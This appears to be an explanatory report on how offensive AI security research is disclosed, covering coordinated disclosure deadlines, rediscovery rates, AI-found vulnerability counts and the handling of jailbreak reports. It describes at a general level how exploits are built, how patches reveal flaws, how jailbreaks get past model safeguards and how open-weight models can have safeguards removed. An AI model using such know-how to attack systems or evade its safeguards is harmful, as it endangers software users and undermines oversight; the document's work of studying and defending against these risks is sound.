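# Disclosing offensive AI security research and judging how much defence is enough

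## Software vulnerabilities, exploits and what there is to disclose

Offensive AI security research uses AI to find software flaws and break into computers through them, or studies how to attack AI systems. People searched for software flaws by hand long before language models existed, and over about thirty years they developed customs about what a finder should disclose and to whom. AI has changed the scale of the work. In the weeks after April 2026, the AI company Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview, a model then closed to the general public, to find more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

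Such a result raises three questions. What should someone who has it disclose, to whom and when? How much should the people who build and run software spend on defence, when they must decide before any attack shows whether it was enough? And when do the answers to these two questions push rival companies or states into a race, where each builds up because it cannot see what the other has?

### One flaw, from mistake to installed patch

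In an invented example, a programmer writes a small library, a piece of code that other programs can use, for opening photographs. Each photograph file contains a caption, preceded by a number giving the caption's length in bytes. The library sets aside 256 bytes of memory for the caption and then copies in as many bytes as the number specifies, without checking that it is 256 or less. Ordinary photographs cause no trouble. Over the years, the makers of a phone, a messaging app and a hospital records system all build the library into their products.

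The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or in an AI system that someone can use to make it do what its owner forbids. A caption of 400 bytes spills 144 bytes into neighbouring memory. If the program keeps the address of its next instruction there, whoever sent the photograph can choose what the phone does next. The flaw is also a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no patch, usually because the maker does not know about it.

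Someone may find the flaw by reading the code, by feeding the library malformed files until it crashes, or by setting an AI model to do either. An exploit is a working program or method that uses a vulnerability. To turn a crash into an exploit, an attacker has to work out which bytes land where in memory, get past the operating system's protections and make the result reliable. Many researchers stop at a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw is real. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) cites recent benchmarks that treat detection, proof of concept, reproduction and patching as distinct capabilities, so a model's success at one does not establish how well it does the others.

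Mythos Preview completed two of these steps on wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. It found a vulnerability and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and so host a fake bank website that looks legitimate to visitors. When Anthropic described the case in May 2026, a patch already existed, but the company was still withholding its full technical analysis.

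In the example of the invented library, an honest finder reports the flaw to the maintainer on day 0. The maintainer adds the missing check and releases the new version on day 47. A change to software that removes a vulnerability is called a patch, and it protects only those who install it. The phone maker has to add the new version to its own software, test it and send out an update, and the hospital may delay installing it for months. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws that its models find. It lists a flaw as patched once maintainers have released a fix, and warns that this does not guarantee wide installation.

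Meanwhile the patch reveals the flaw, because anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see the added check. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, explains in an account of its disclosure policy (2019) that attackers do study patches this way and quickly work out the details, even when the software's maker and the flaw's finder don't publish them. An N-day is a vulnerability that is public but patched on only some devices. Anthropic attributes a large fraction of the real-world harm in cybersecurity to N-days.

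The maintainer could have tried to close this gap with an embargo, an agreed period in which those who know of a vulnerability stay silent while vendors prepare patches. The phone maker, the app's developer and the hospital's supplier would then all have had their updates ready on the same day. But an embargo binds only the people who agreed to it. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim negotiated five days of silence with the distributors of Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers. Third parties who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch, as The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* recounts. Google Project Zero does not share its reports with affected third parties by default, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower patches.

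### Why attackers and defenders want the same research

In this example, the attacker and the maintainer both need to know that the library copies the caption without checking its length. Finding this flaw is the first step in either breaking into the phone or repairing it, which makes the research dual-use. A tool that finds vulnerabilities works equally well for attackers and maintainers, and no one can tell from its output what the user will do with it.

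After that first step, an attacker needs one reliable exploit and some devices without the patch, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else, release it and get it onto every device. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has passed reports between people who find flaws and software makers for decades, says one goal of disclosure is to reduce the number of vulnerable installations as quickly as possible.

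The overlap also limits what an AI developer can achieve by making its model refuse requests. A refusal that stops a criminal from probing a bank's software also stops the bank's own testers. For this reason, Anthropic runs a verification programme that lifts certain safeguards for security professionals with a legitimate purpose. The developer then has to judge the person, because the request alone provides too little information.

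### From secrecy to the 90-day deadline

For a long time, people who found a flaw chose between two extremes, full secrecy and full disclosure. Under full secrecy, the finder tells no one except perhaps the maker, and the public never learns of the flaw. Some makers prefer this, but it gives them little reason to fix the flaw quickly. Under full disclosure, as CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* defines it, the finder publishes everything at once, including a proof of concept, and gives the maker less than a day's warning or none. This forces the maker to act and lets users protect themselves, but it also gives attackers the details before a patch exists. Bugtraq, a 1990s mailing list, became a regular place to publish such disclosures.

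The compromises date from 2000. In June a hacker who called himself Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, which a chronology kept at the University of Fribourg describes as the first attempt to formalise how someone who finds a vulnerability should deal with the software's maker. The policy aimed for a joint announcement with a patch and let the finder decide how much technical detail to add. In October CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed, except in extenuating circumstances. CERT/CC said it had not chosen a shorter period because 45 days was already a tough deadline for a large organisation. Its team leader Shawn Hernan told ZDNet UK (2000) that the industry was "moving away from polar extremes".

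The new practice was first called responsible disclosure. Schepherd (2003) tried to define the term and found no formal, accepted standard for it. Makers called finders irresponsible for publishing flaws without a patch, and finders said the same of makers who left flaws unpatched. To avoid the value judgement, CERT/CC and many other organisations adopted the term coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker first and the public later, usually after a patch or a fixed deadline.

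Who sets the disclosure date remained in dispute. Google's researchers let software makers set it for over a decade, and Google Project Zero says the results were not "particularly compelling", with many fixes taking more than six months and some never arriving. The team therefore set a deadline of 90 days. In February 2015 Google (2015) extended it to the whole company, calling it "middle-of-the-road" compared with 45 days at CERT/CC, 90 at Yahoo and 120 at the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports on to makers. The 90-day deadline therefore rests on a comparison with other organisations' deadlines and a judgement of what makers could manage, not on a measurement of how long a vulnerability stays unknown to attackers.

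Software makers usually met the deadline. By July 2025 Google Project Zero had applied it to 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published only 95 of them without a patch. These are Google's own figures, and the only comparison is with its experience before the deadline, but one maker's responses became 40% faster over seven years of reports on the same product.

The convention also gives users time to install an early patch. Under Anthropic's version, the finder publishes after 90 days or, if the maker releases a patch sooner, around 45 days after the patch. The flaw in the invented library, patched on day 47, would be described in public around day 92. Project Zero's version, in force from 2021 until November 2026, allowed 30 days after the patch. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the same example of a patch on day 47, with publication on day 77. If the maker produced no patch, Project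 Zero published the details on day 90.

Not everyone follows the 90-day convention. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the company's disclosure timelines open-ended by default, because OpenAI expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that take longer to resolve. In China, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), regulations in force since September 2021 require makers to report vulnerabilities in their products to a ministry within two days and forbid researchers to publish details before a fix is available. AI has also put pressure on the 90-day deadline, and both Google and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines in November 2026.

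### Five things to disclose or keep

The 90-day convention sets the timing for disclosing a single vulnerability in a product whose maker the finder can identify. It fits flaws in AI systems less well. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting such flaws, notes that existing disclosure processes have no precedent for many cases specific to machine learning. Offensive AI research also produces working exploits, methods for finding vulnerabilities, measurements of what a model can do, and models. These differ in who usually holds them and in whether the holder can take a disclosure back.

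Knowledge of a single vulnerability is usually limited to its finder and the software's maker, sometimes a coordinator between them, and possibly an attacker who found it independently. Nobody can withdraw the details after publication, but they become less useful to attackers as users install the patch. The finder can also disclose only some of the information. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced within about a week of each report which maker received it, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires, without technical detail (Willis, 2025). Anthropic discloses even less at first, publishing a hash of each finding. A hash is a string of characters computed from the text, and nobody can in practice recover the text from it. Once the details are published, anyone can recompute the hash and check that Anthropic had the finding when it claimed to.

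A working exploit belongs to whoever did the extra work of building it, who may be a researcher, a security firm, a government or a criminal. Publishing it is again irreversible, and the exploit keeps working against every unpatched device. The two most influential disclosers disagree about whether to publish exploits. CERT/CC refused to distribute them because, in its experience, they benefit few people compared with the number harmed by malicious users. Google Project Zero does publish proofs of concept, so that administrators can decide which patches to install first and defenders can learn to detect an attack. It argues that its code is typically one part of a longer exploit chain, and that anyone able to build the rest could have managed without it. That argument was sound when building the rest took scarce skill, but it weakens as models learn to supply that skill.

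Methods for finding vulnerabilities include instructions to a model, the software that steers it through a large body of code, and the procedure for sorting real flaws from false alarms. AI developers and security teams hold most of these methods. A published method cannot be recalled, and patching the flaws it finds does not make it useless, because it can be applied to other programs. Defenders also benefit from this, and holders have made different choices about whom to share their methods with. Anthropic gives the tools that it and its partners used with Mythos Preview to the security teams of qualifying customers on request, while the network company Cisco has published the specification of its own evaluation system for anyone to use.

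A measurement records how well a model finds or exploits vulnerabilities. The developer usually has it first, along with outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. When Anthropic judged that details of its partners' findings would put users at risk, it released totals and a few examples instead. A total contains no instructions for an attack, but criminals and rival states learn from it that the capability exists and is worth pursuing, and they will still know this after newer models have made the number obsolete.

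The model is the most consequential of the five, because anyone who can use it freely can produce the other four. Its developer normally keeps it on its own servers and decides who may use it. In a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Elly Rostoum observes that Anthropic in practice behaves like a regulator by setting the terms of disclosure and access for Mythos. Such access can be withdrawn. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted defenders, and three days later the US government used its export-control powers to pull the model back, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly briefing on disclosure policy. A recall stops further use, but users keep whatever they have already found. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight, cannot be recalled because the copies are on other people's computers.

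## When publishing a finding helps defenders more than attackers

Computer security experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) worked out when each holds. He asks how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. Publishing the code of a widely used program may help defenders a lot and attackers little, whereas publishing a map of a minefield mostly helps attackers. Some information helps both sides a great deal, which is a reason to share it only with a chosen group, and some is already so widely known that publishing it changes nothing.

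Swire attributes the difference between computers and minefields to how often an attacker can try. A hidden defence works best against the first attack, because attackers learn from each attempt. Hackers can easily attack mass-market software, firewalls and encryption over and over, so they soon learn whatever the defender was hiding. An attacker who wants to break the photo library from the invented example can run a copy at home and feed it a million malformed files without anyone noticing. Swire also finds that disclosure helps defenders more when a product has many users, nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and nobody can order users to install a fix. All three conditions hold for the photo library, whose maintainer does not know which products contain it.

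Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, turned the question into a model of a government and a terrorist group. In its simplest version there is one target with one weakness. If the government publishes what it knows, terrorists are more likely to learn of the weakness, but so are the people who could protect the target, and an attack becomes less likely to succeed. Call the chance that the attacker knows of the weakness k, and the chance that an attack then succeeds s. If an attacker who knows always attacks, the chance of a successful attack is k × s. Publishing raises k and lowers s, and it pays when the product falls. (The model also counts the political cost to officials if terrorists strike a target they have written about.)

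Suppose the photo library has no patch yet, and a public warning would cut an attack's chance of success from 80% to 20% because many users would switch captions off. Suppose also that every attacker reads the warning. The chance of a successful attack is then 20%. Without the warning, it is 80% multiplied by the chance that attackers know of the flaw anyway. The two are equal when that chance is 25%, so the warning reduces harm if the chance is higher and increases harm if it is lower. This threshold is the success rate after publication divided by the success rate before. If users can do almost nothing with the warning, the threshold is close to 100% and the finder should wait for the patch.

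Shapiro and Siegel separately consider general information, meaning data that someone could analyse to discover unknown weaknesses. In AI security, a published method for finding flaws works in much the same way. Publishing such information speeds up the search on both sides, and is worthwhile if defenders find and fix weaknesses sufficiently faster than attackers find them. In one of their cases, researchers used public test data on fingerprint readers to study the system that screened visitors to the United States. They found that a known terrorist could evade detection by degrading the quality of his fingerprints, and that scanning more fingers of people with poor prints would largely solve this. A terrorist could have used the same data to discover the weakness before anyone proposed the fix.

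The model assumes a government that wants only what is best for society, and Shapiro and Siegel believe that society is usually better at analysis than a terrorist cell. That belief is reasonable when the attackers are a small underground group with no research staff, but less so when they are a state's hackers or criminals who can rent or download a capable AI model.

### What attackers gain from a publication

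AI researchers took up the argument in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics borrowed arguments from the same field. Two master's students rebuilt a version of the model and published it to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that arguments that work for software flaws may fail for AI research, and set out the factors that determine whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers in any field.

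Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Outsiders can't easily see how far it spreads among attackers. A reply to Swire on the Shostack + Friends Blog distinguishes public, restricted and underground markets in such information. Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept that publishing is harmless because a rival group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, everything gets published, so they advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to take.

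Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that attackers will get offensive AI whatever researchers do. They have in mind an attacker who wants money and does not care who the victim is. He can run an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, send AI agents against thousands of targets at once, and make a profit even if most attempts fail. They conclude that defenders should build offensive agents first, but keep them inside audited test networks and use what they learn to build separate, defensive-only agents. They therefore support doing the research, but not publishing everything it produces. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that one should count all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. A state may be able to repeat the research without help when a small criminal group cannot.

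The next factor is how well attackers can use what they read. They have to come across the publication, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made exploit code widens this zone to include people with little skill, while a deep scientific insight widens it to include very good teams, who might not have had the idea themselves. In an AI publication, the insight matters most to strong teams, the code to weaker ones, and the trained parameters to those who can't afford to train a model.

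AI has since moved both edges of this zone. Someone who can't write an exploit may now get one from a model by giving it only a description of the flaw. More people can also find flaws without reading about them, so a publication adds less. On the first effect, a PentesterLab blog post (2026) gives one practitioner's opinion that working back from a public patch to the flaw used to take time and skill but now takes little more than curiosity and a language model.

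Defensive knowledge can help attackers too. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, and also used it to detect them. When the team removed the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way before publishing them, which Shevlane and Dafoe count as a reason not to give the detector to everyone.

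### What defenders gain, and whether AI is different

Defenders may also have the knowledge already. They learn nothing new from a warning if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, but knowing about a particular flaw is valuable when a system has thousands of hidden ones. The benefit then depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

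Software does well on the last two. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, makers can often produce a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He knew of no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and owners would have had to replace the locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he was following the custom of his own field. Research on enriching uranium favours attackers even more, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help defenders build better bunkers.

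Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI research is closer to the locks than to software, because AI is often used to exploit social habits. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that habit. A detector for artificial voices might exist, but using it would mean monitoring calls and raising false alarms. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

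They call this analysis preliminary, and it rests on examples of text and voice generation rather than on any count of outcomes. Offensive AI security research in 2026 differs because much of it is about software. If an AI model finds the missing check in the photo library, the maintainer adds the check as if a person had found it. The comparison with software vulnerabilities is therefore correct here, although the patch still has to reach the hospital. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on vulnerabilities that finders disclosed in full with attacks on those they disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and to more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. Because the study compares two kinds of disclosure, it supports coordinated disclosure over immediate publication, but it is not evidence for permanent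 silence.

Shevlane and Dafoe's warning holds for methods and models, though for a different reason from the one they stress. To protect against a published method for finding flaws, defenders would have to apply it to every program worth attacking and fix what they found before attackers found the same flaws. A single flaw found by AI resembles other software vulnerabilities, but the technique that found it resembles the master-key paper. One publication may contain both, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI research as a whole resembles software vulnerabilities.

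### Why rediscovery decides the case for silence

A finder who stays silent denies defenders whatever they would have gained from the finding. The only benefit of silence is that attackers don't learn of the flaw, and that benefit ends once an attacker finds it too. Rediscovery is the independent discovery of a vulnerability that someone else has already found, and its rate largely determines k in the calculation above.

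The best-known low estimate comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Zero days, thousands of nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities and their exploits, which outsiders rarely see, and checked which vulnerabilities later became publicly known. They estimated that after one year, others had found about 5.7% of a stockpile. On average, 6.9 years passed between a vulnerability's private discovery and its public disclosure. Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero-Day Software Vulnerabilities Have A Lifespan of Almost Seven Years* reported that this made stockpiling a reasonable option for both attackers and defenders.

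The figure describes only one collection, and people who build exploits for a living may choose flaws that are unusually hard to find. An attacker who found one of the flaws and kept quiet would not show up in public records, so the true rate could be higher. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and other software, and estimated that between 15% and 20% were found independently at least twice within a year. Many people search these products, often for a reward, so one would expect more overlap than in a private collection. Estimates of how long flaws last also vary with the data. A later RAND report gives an average of 1,115 days, about three years, for flaws in companies' IT infrastructure.

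If the chance of rediscovery is the same every day, these rates also give the chance of rediscovery before a 90-day deadline. When 5.7% of flaws are rediscovered within a year, 94.3% are not, and the share not rediscovered within 90 days is 0.943 raised to the power 90/365, or 98.6%. The chance of rediscovery within 90 days is therefore about 1.4%. At a much faster hypothetical rate, an even chance every 45 days, half of the flaws would not have been rediscovered after 45 days and a quarter after 90, so the chance of rediscovery within 90 days would be 75%.

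The table below applies these rates to the photo library example, where an attack succeeds 80% of the time without a warning and 20% of the time with one. It counts every rediscovery as an attacker's.

| Rate of rediscovery | Chance within 90 days | Successful attack if the finder is silent | Successful attack after a public warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (Ablon and Bogart) | 1.4% | 1.1% | 20% |
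| 20% a year (upper estimate of Herr, Schneier and Morris) | 5.4% | 4.3% | 20% |
| 50% every 45 days (invented) | 75% | 60% | 20% |

At either measured rate, 90 days of silence is much safer than a warning without a patch, but at the invented rate the warning is three times safer. With these success rates, the warning becomes safer than silence when the chance of rediscovery in 90 days passes 25%, or about 69% a year. That is more than three times the highest measured rate in the table.

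The assumption of a constant rate is rough. At a steady 5.7% a year, the average flaw would last about 17 years, not 6.9, so either the risk changes as a flaw ages or the two RAND figures measure different events. Some rediscoverers are also honest, and if one reports the flaw to the maker, nobody is worse off, although the first finder has learned that others can find it.

Both studies also predate the use of AI to find flaws. Two people who give the same model the same code may well get the same flaw, whereas they may look in different places if they search by hand. This and the duplicate reports and broken embargoes of 2026 are reasons to expect faster rediscovery, but they aren't enough to estimate a rate.

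### Does finding vulnerabilities pay at all?

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned whether people should look for flaws in order to fix them if rediscovery is rare. An honest finder's work protects people only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw. Suppose that a program contains 10,000 flaws, all equally easy to find. If one is fixed, the chance that an attacker would have found that flaw next is 1 in 10,000. Meanwhile, attackers learn from the announcement and the patch about a flaw they probably did not know, and they can use it against everyone who has not installed the patch. Rescorla looked at how often people reported flaws in existing products as those products aged. If searching were leaving fewer flaws to find, the reports should have become rarer, but he found no clear sign that they did.

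Replies disputed both the claim that rediscovery is rare and the claim that the pool of flaws is bottomless. Andy Ozment (2005) found that too many of Microsoft's security bulletins credited more than one independent finder for rediscovery to be negligible. *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006), followed the operating system OpenBSD over several years. Reports of flaws that had been in the code since the start of the study declined over time, as one would expect if the pool were running low. OpenBSD's developers care about security more than most, though, so the result may not carry over to a neglected photo library. Some flaws are also easier to find than others, and honest finders tend to remove the easy ones, which an attacker would probably have found next.

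The disagreement shows a problem with Shevlane and Dafoe's account of software. They say attackers are likely to have the knowledge anyway, because flaws are easy to find and in constant supply. But while an attacker is likely to find some flaw, it is unlikely to be the one the researcher is about to publish. If the supply is very large, disclosing a single flaw tells attackers something new and leaves them almost as many others to find.

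AI changes this calculation because it can find flaws in bulk. If there were a million serious flaws to find, the ten thousand that Anthropic and its partners found would be only 1% of them, which is close to the situation Rescorla described. But they would be half of a pool of twenty thousand, and fixing them would then remove much of what attackers could find. Rescorla's objection therefore now depends on how many vulnerabilities remain, which people can only estimate, and on whether maintainers can patch them as fast as models report them.

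### Weaknesses in AI models

The best-known weaknesses of AI models are jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. One of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors is how easily a fix can be spread, and for jailbreaks this depends on who runs the model. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, which can make spreading a fix easier than for ordinary software. But Zhuo and colleagues point out that with an open-weight model, there is no effective way to update the safeguards in copies that other people hold.

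The harder question is whether a clean fix exists. The maintainer of the photo library can add a check and show that captions over 256 bytes no longer get through. A model has no single faulty line to correct. Its developer can train it further or add a filter, but a variant of the same technique may still work. Google has declined to handle jailbreaks through disclosure programmes, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this and say that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both can be true, because a developer may be able to block one class quickly but never finish blocking them all.

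Anyone who finds such a weakness has few places to take it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes in August 2026. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological and chemical weapons, both companies ran reward programmes that researchers had to apply to join. Members signed a non-disclosure agreement and could not see the criteria the company used to grade their findings. Anthropic's terms forbade them to discuss even a resolved finding outside the programme without its consent. But its channel for jailbreaks that help with hacking let anyone report without signing an agreement, publish after settling the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models had the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a serious jailbreak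 to the address SpaceXAI gives for such cases and received only an automated reply.

Both writers have a stake in this, Barton-Cooper as a frustrated reporter and Gleave as head of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Readers can easily check their description of the channels against the companies' published terms. They attribute the silence to developers' fear that a written report could later serve as evidence of negligence, which is plausible but harder to establish.

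Confidentiality is easier to justify for AI systems than for software. If a flaw has no clean fix, the working method stays useful to attackers after the first repair, so publishing it in full may never help defenders more than attackers. But an open-ended ban on disclosure covers more than the method. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and the ban may prevent the researcher from warning those other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe the finding in general terms after a fix or a fixed period. In the long run, they want an independent clearing house that grades reports by a common standard, informs every affected developer at the same time under a limited embargo, and publishes how long fixes take. CERT/CC has done similar work for software since 1988, and the FLARE-AI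 tool began routing reports about AI systems to CERT/CC in July 2026.

### Why researchers publish more attacks than defences

Publishing a weakness helps defenders only if someone then works on the defence. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) tried to measure how academic effort divides between attack and defence, using the works cited in 16 review papers on the security and privacy of AI. Annotators labelled a cited paper as attack if it mainly demonstrated, improved or evaluated a way to exploit a weakness, and as defence if it mainly prevented, detected or reduced such exploitation. They judged by the title and the review's description of the paper, and read the abstract if they were still unsure. Zhang excluded surveys, datasets and papers in which neither attack nor defence dominated.

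This left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers. At security conferences and journals, attacks outnumbered defences by 189 to 90, or about two to one. At AI venues the count was 332 to 297. The large security conferences all had more attack papers than defence papers, while NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the main AI conferences, each had slightly more defence papers. The computer vision conference CVPR was an exception among AI venues, with more than four attack papers for every defence paper.

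The totals depend heavily on which reviews are included. One review, about a single family of attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, about a kind of defence with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Zhang's counts for all 16 reviews add up to 1.4 attack papers for each defence paper, counting a paper again each time another review cites it. Leaving out the first review lowers the ratio to 1.1, and leaving out the second raises it to 1.9. Attacks outnumber defences in all three cases, but the size of the lead depends as much on which reviews exist as on the field. The counts also omit papers that none of the reviews cite and defences that companies use without publishing them.

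Zhang attributes the imbalance to what earns a publication. An attack paper succeeds if it breaks one system under favourable conditions. Referees expect a defence to hold against many attacks, including ones designed to defeat it, without making the model slower or less useful. Even then, the next attack paper may refute it. The gap between security and AI venues fits this explanation, because the mix of attack and defence papers on similar subjects differs depending on who referees them. It would also fit the simpler explanation that people who like breaking systems send their work to security conferences. Zhang also discusses the objection that many defences already exist but go unused because they cost too much, slow systems down or require new hardware. If so, a shortage of papers may not be the main obstacle, and organisations need engineers to install these defences more than they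 need further research.

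## How a vulnerability found by AI gets reported and patched

Coordinated disclosure has six steps: identifying a candidate flaw, validating it, reporting it to the maintainer, writing a patch, publishing an advisory and installing the patch. Anthropic publishes counts for the first five steps in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The companies with early access to Mythos Preview mostly fix their own products without publishing such counts, so the open-source figures are the best evidence of where the process slows.

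### From candidate to installed fix

By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which had produced 23,019 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that no one has yet checked. In the invented photo library, a candidate could be a note that a 400-byte caption crashes the program. The model rated 6,202 of the candidates as high or critical, the top two of four severity levels. Producing candidates is now quick, but the later steps still depend on people.

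Someone has to reproduce each flaw and judge how serious it is. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had done this for 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic projected from this that all 6,202 would yield nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, which is correct only if the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones.

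The 90.6% also counts as "real" any flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Maintainers apply a stricter test. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" Mythos findings in May and was left with one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later reports that curl published, it rejected 19, accepted six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck links those reports to a scanning service that leaves validation to the maintainers, so they don't refute a rate measured on findings that outside firms had checked, but they do show how much work validation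 saves the maintainer.

Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. For 175 of these, the maintainers had asked for findings without outside review, so the severity was the model's estimate. Another 827 confirmed flaws were still to be reported. Before sending a report, the reviewers check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed description.

Some maintainers nevertheless asked Anthropic to slow down, because they needed more time to design patches and were already sorting through many poor AI-generated reports from other people. If a maintainer can fix two flaws a week and receives reports of ten, the other eight wait anyway, each with its own 90-day deadline running. But slower reporting can also delay the most important fix, since a maintainer who hasn't heard of the worst flaw can't fix it first.

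Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws. Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number. First, most reports were still early in their 90 days. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to scan the code for those fixes and probably misses some. Third, there is a real shortage of capacity. Anthropic also says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but an average taken this early leaves out the slow cases, which nobody has patched yet.

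Users then learn from a public advisory which version to install. Of the 75 patched flaws, 65 had an advisory. Many companies start work only when the advisory appears, and they test the patch before deploying it. Testing commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages. The security firm Tuskira estimates three to five months from the private report to a fix running inside a company, according to a summary in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. Tuskira added up the usual length of each stage rather than timing actual patches.

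Patches take longest to install when the vulnerable software is built into other software. Pillow, a real Python image library similar to the invented photo library, often ends up in a product without anyone having chosen it. Its maintainers fixed a critical flaw on 16 October 2026. Ten days later, versions 12 and 13 of the Linux distribution Debian still supplied vulnerable copies, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-112900 no Pillow* (2026). Some devices never get a fix. After attacks on French supermarkets in October, the manufacturer Danfoss said that most of the refrigeration systems that failed were older models it no longer patched.

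### How the counts changed by November

The table covers flaws of every severity, so its May figures are larger than those for high and critical flaws alone. The May figures come from Anthropic's first dashboard and the later ones from its 2 November update. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
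| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Tuskira calculated from the May figures that maintainers had received 16.5 reports for every patch they released. By November they had received another 3,491 reports and released another 532 patches, or about 6.6 reports per patch. Tuskira also treated all 1,596 early reports as verified, although outside firms had reviewed fewer than a third of them. Some reports in the backlog are therefore probably not real vulnerabilities.

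VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a much bleaker count of 217 fixes. It says Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but only 15 fixes. KIberblick compared the two sets of figures and found that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The 629 on the dashboard includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. The larger figure is the better measure of patching. KIberblick still agrees with VulnCheck that the burden falls on maintainers. It also points out that the 94.2% validity rate Anthropic gave in November covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms had reviewed.

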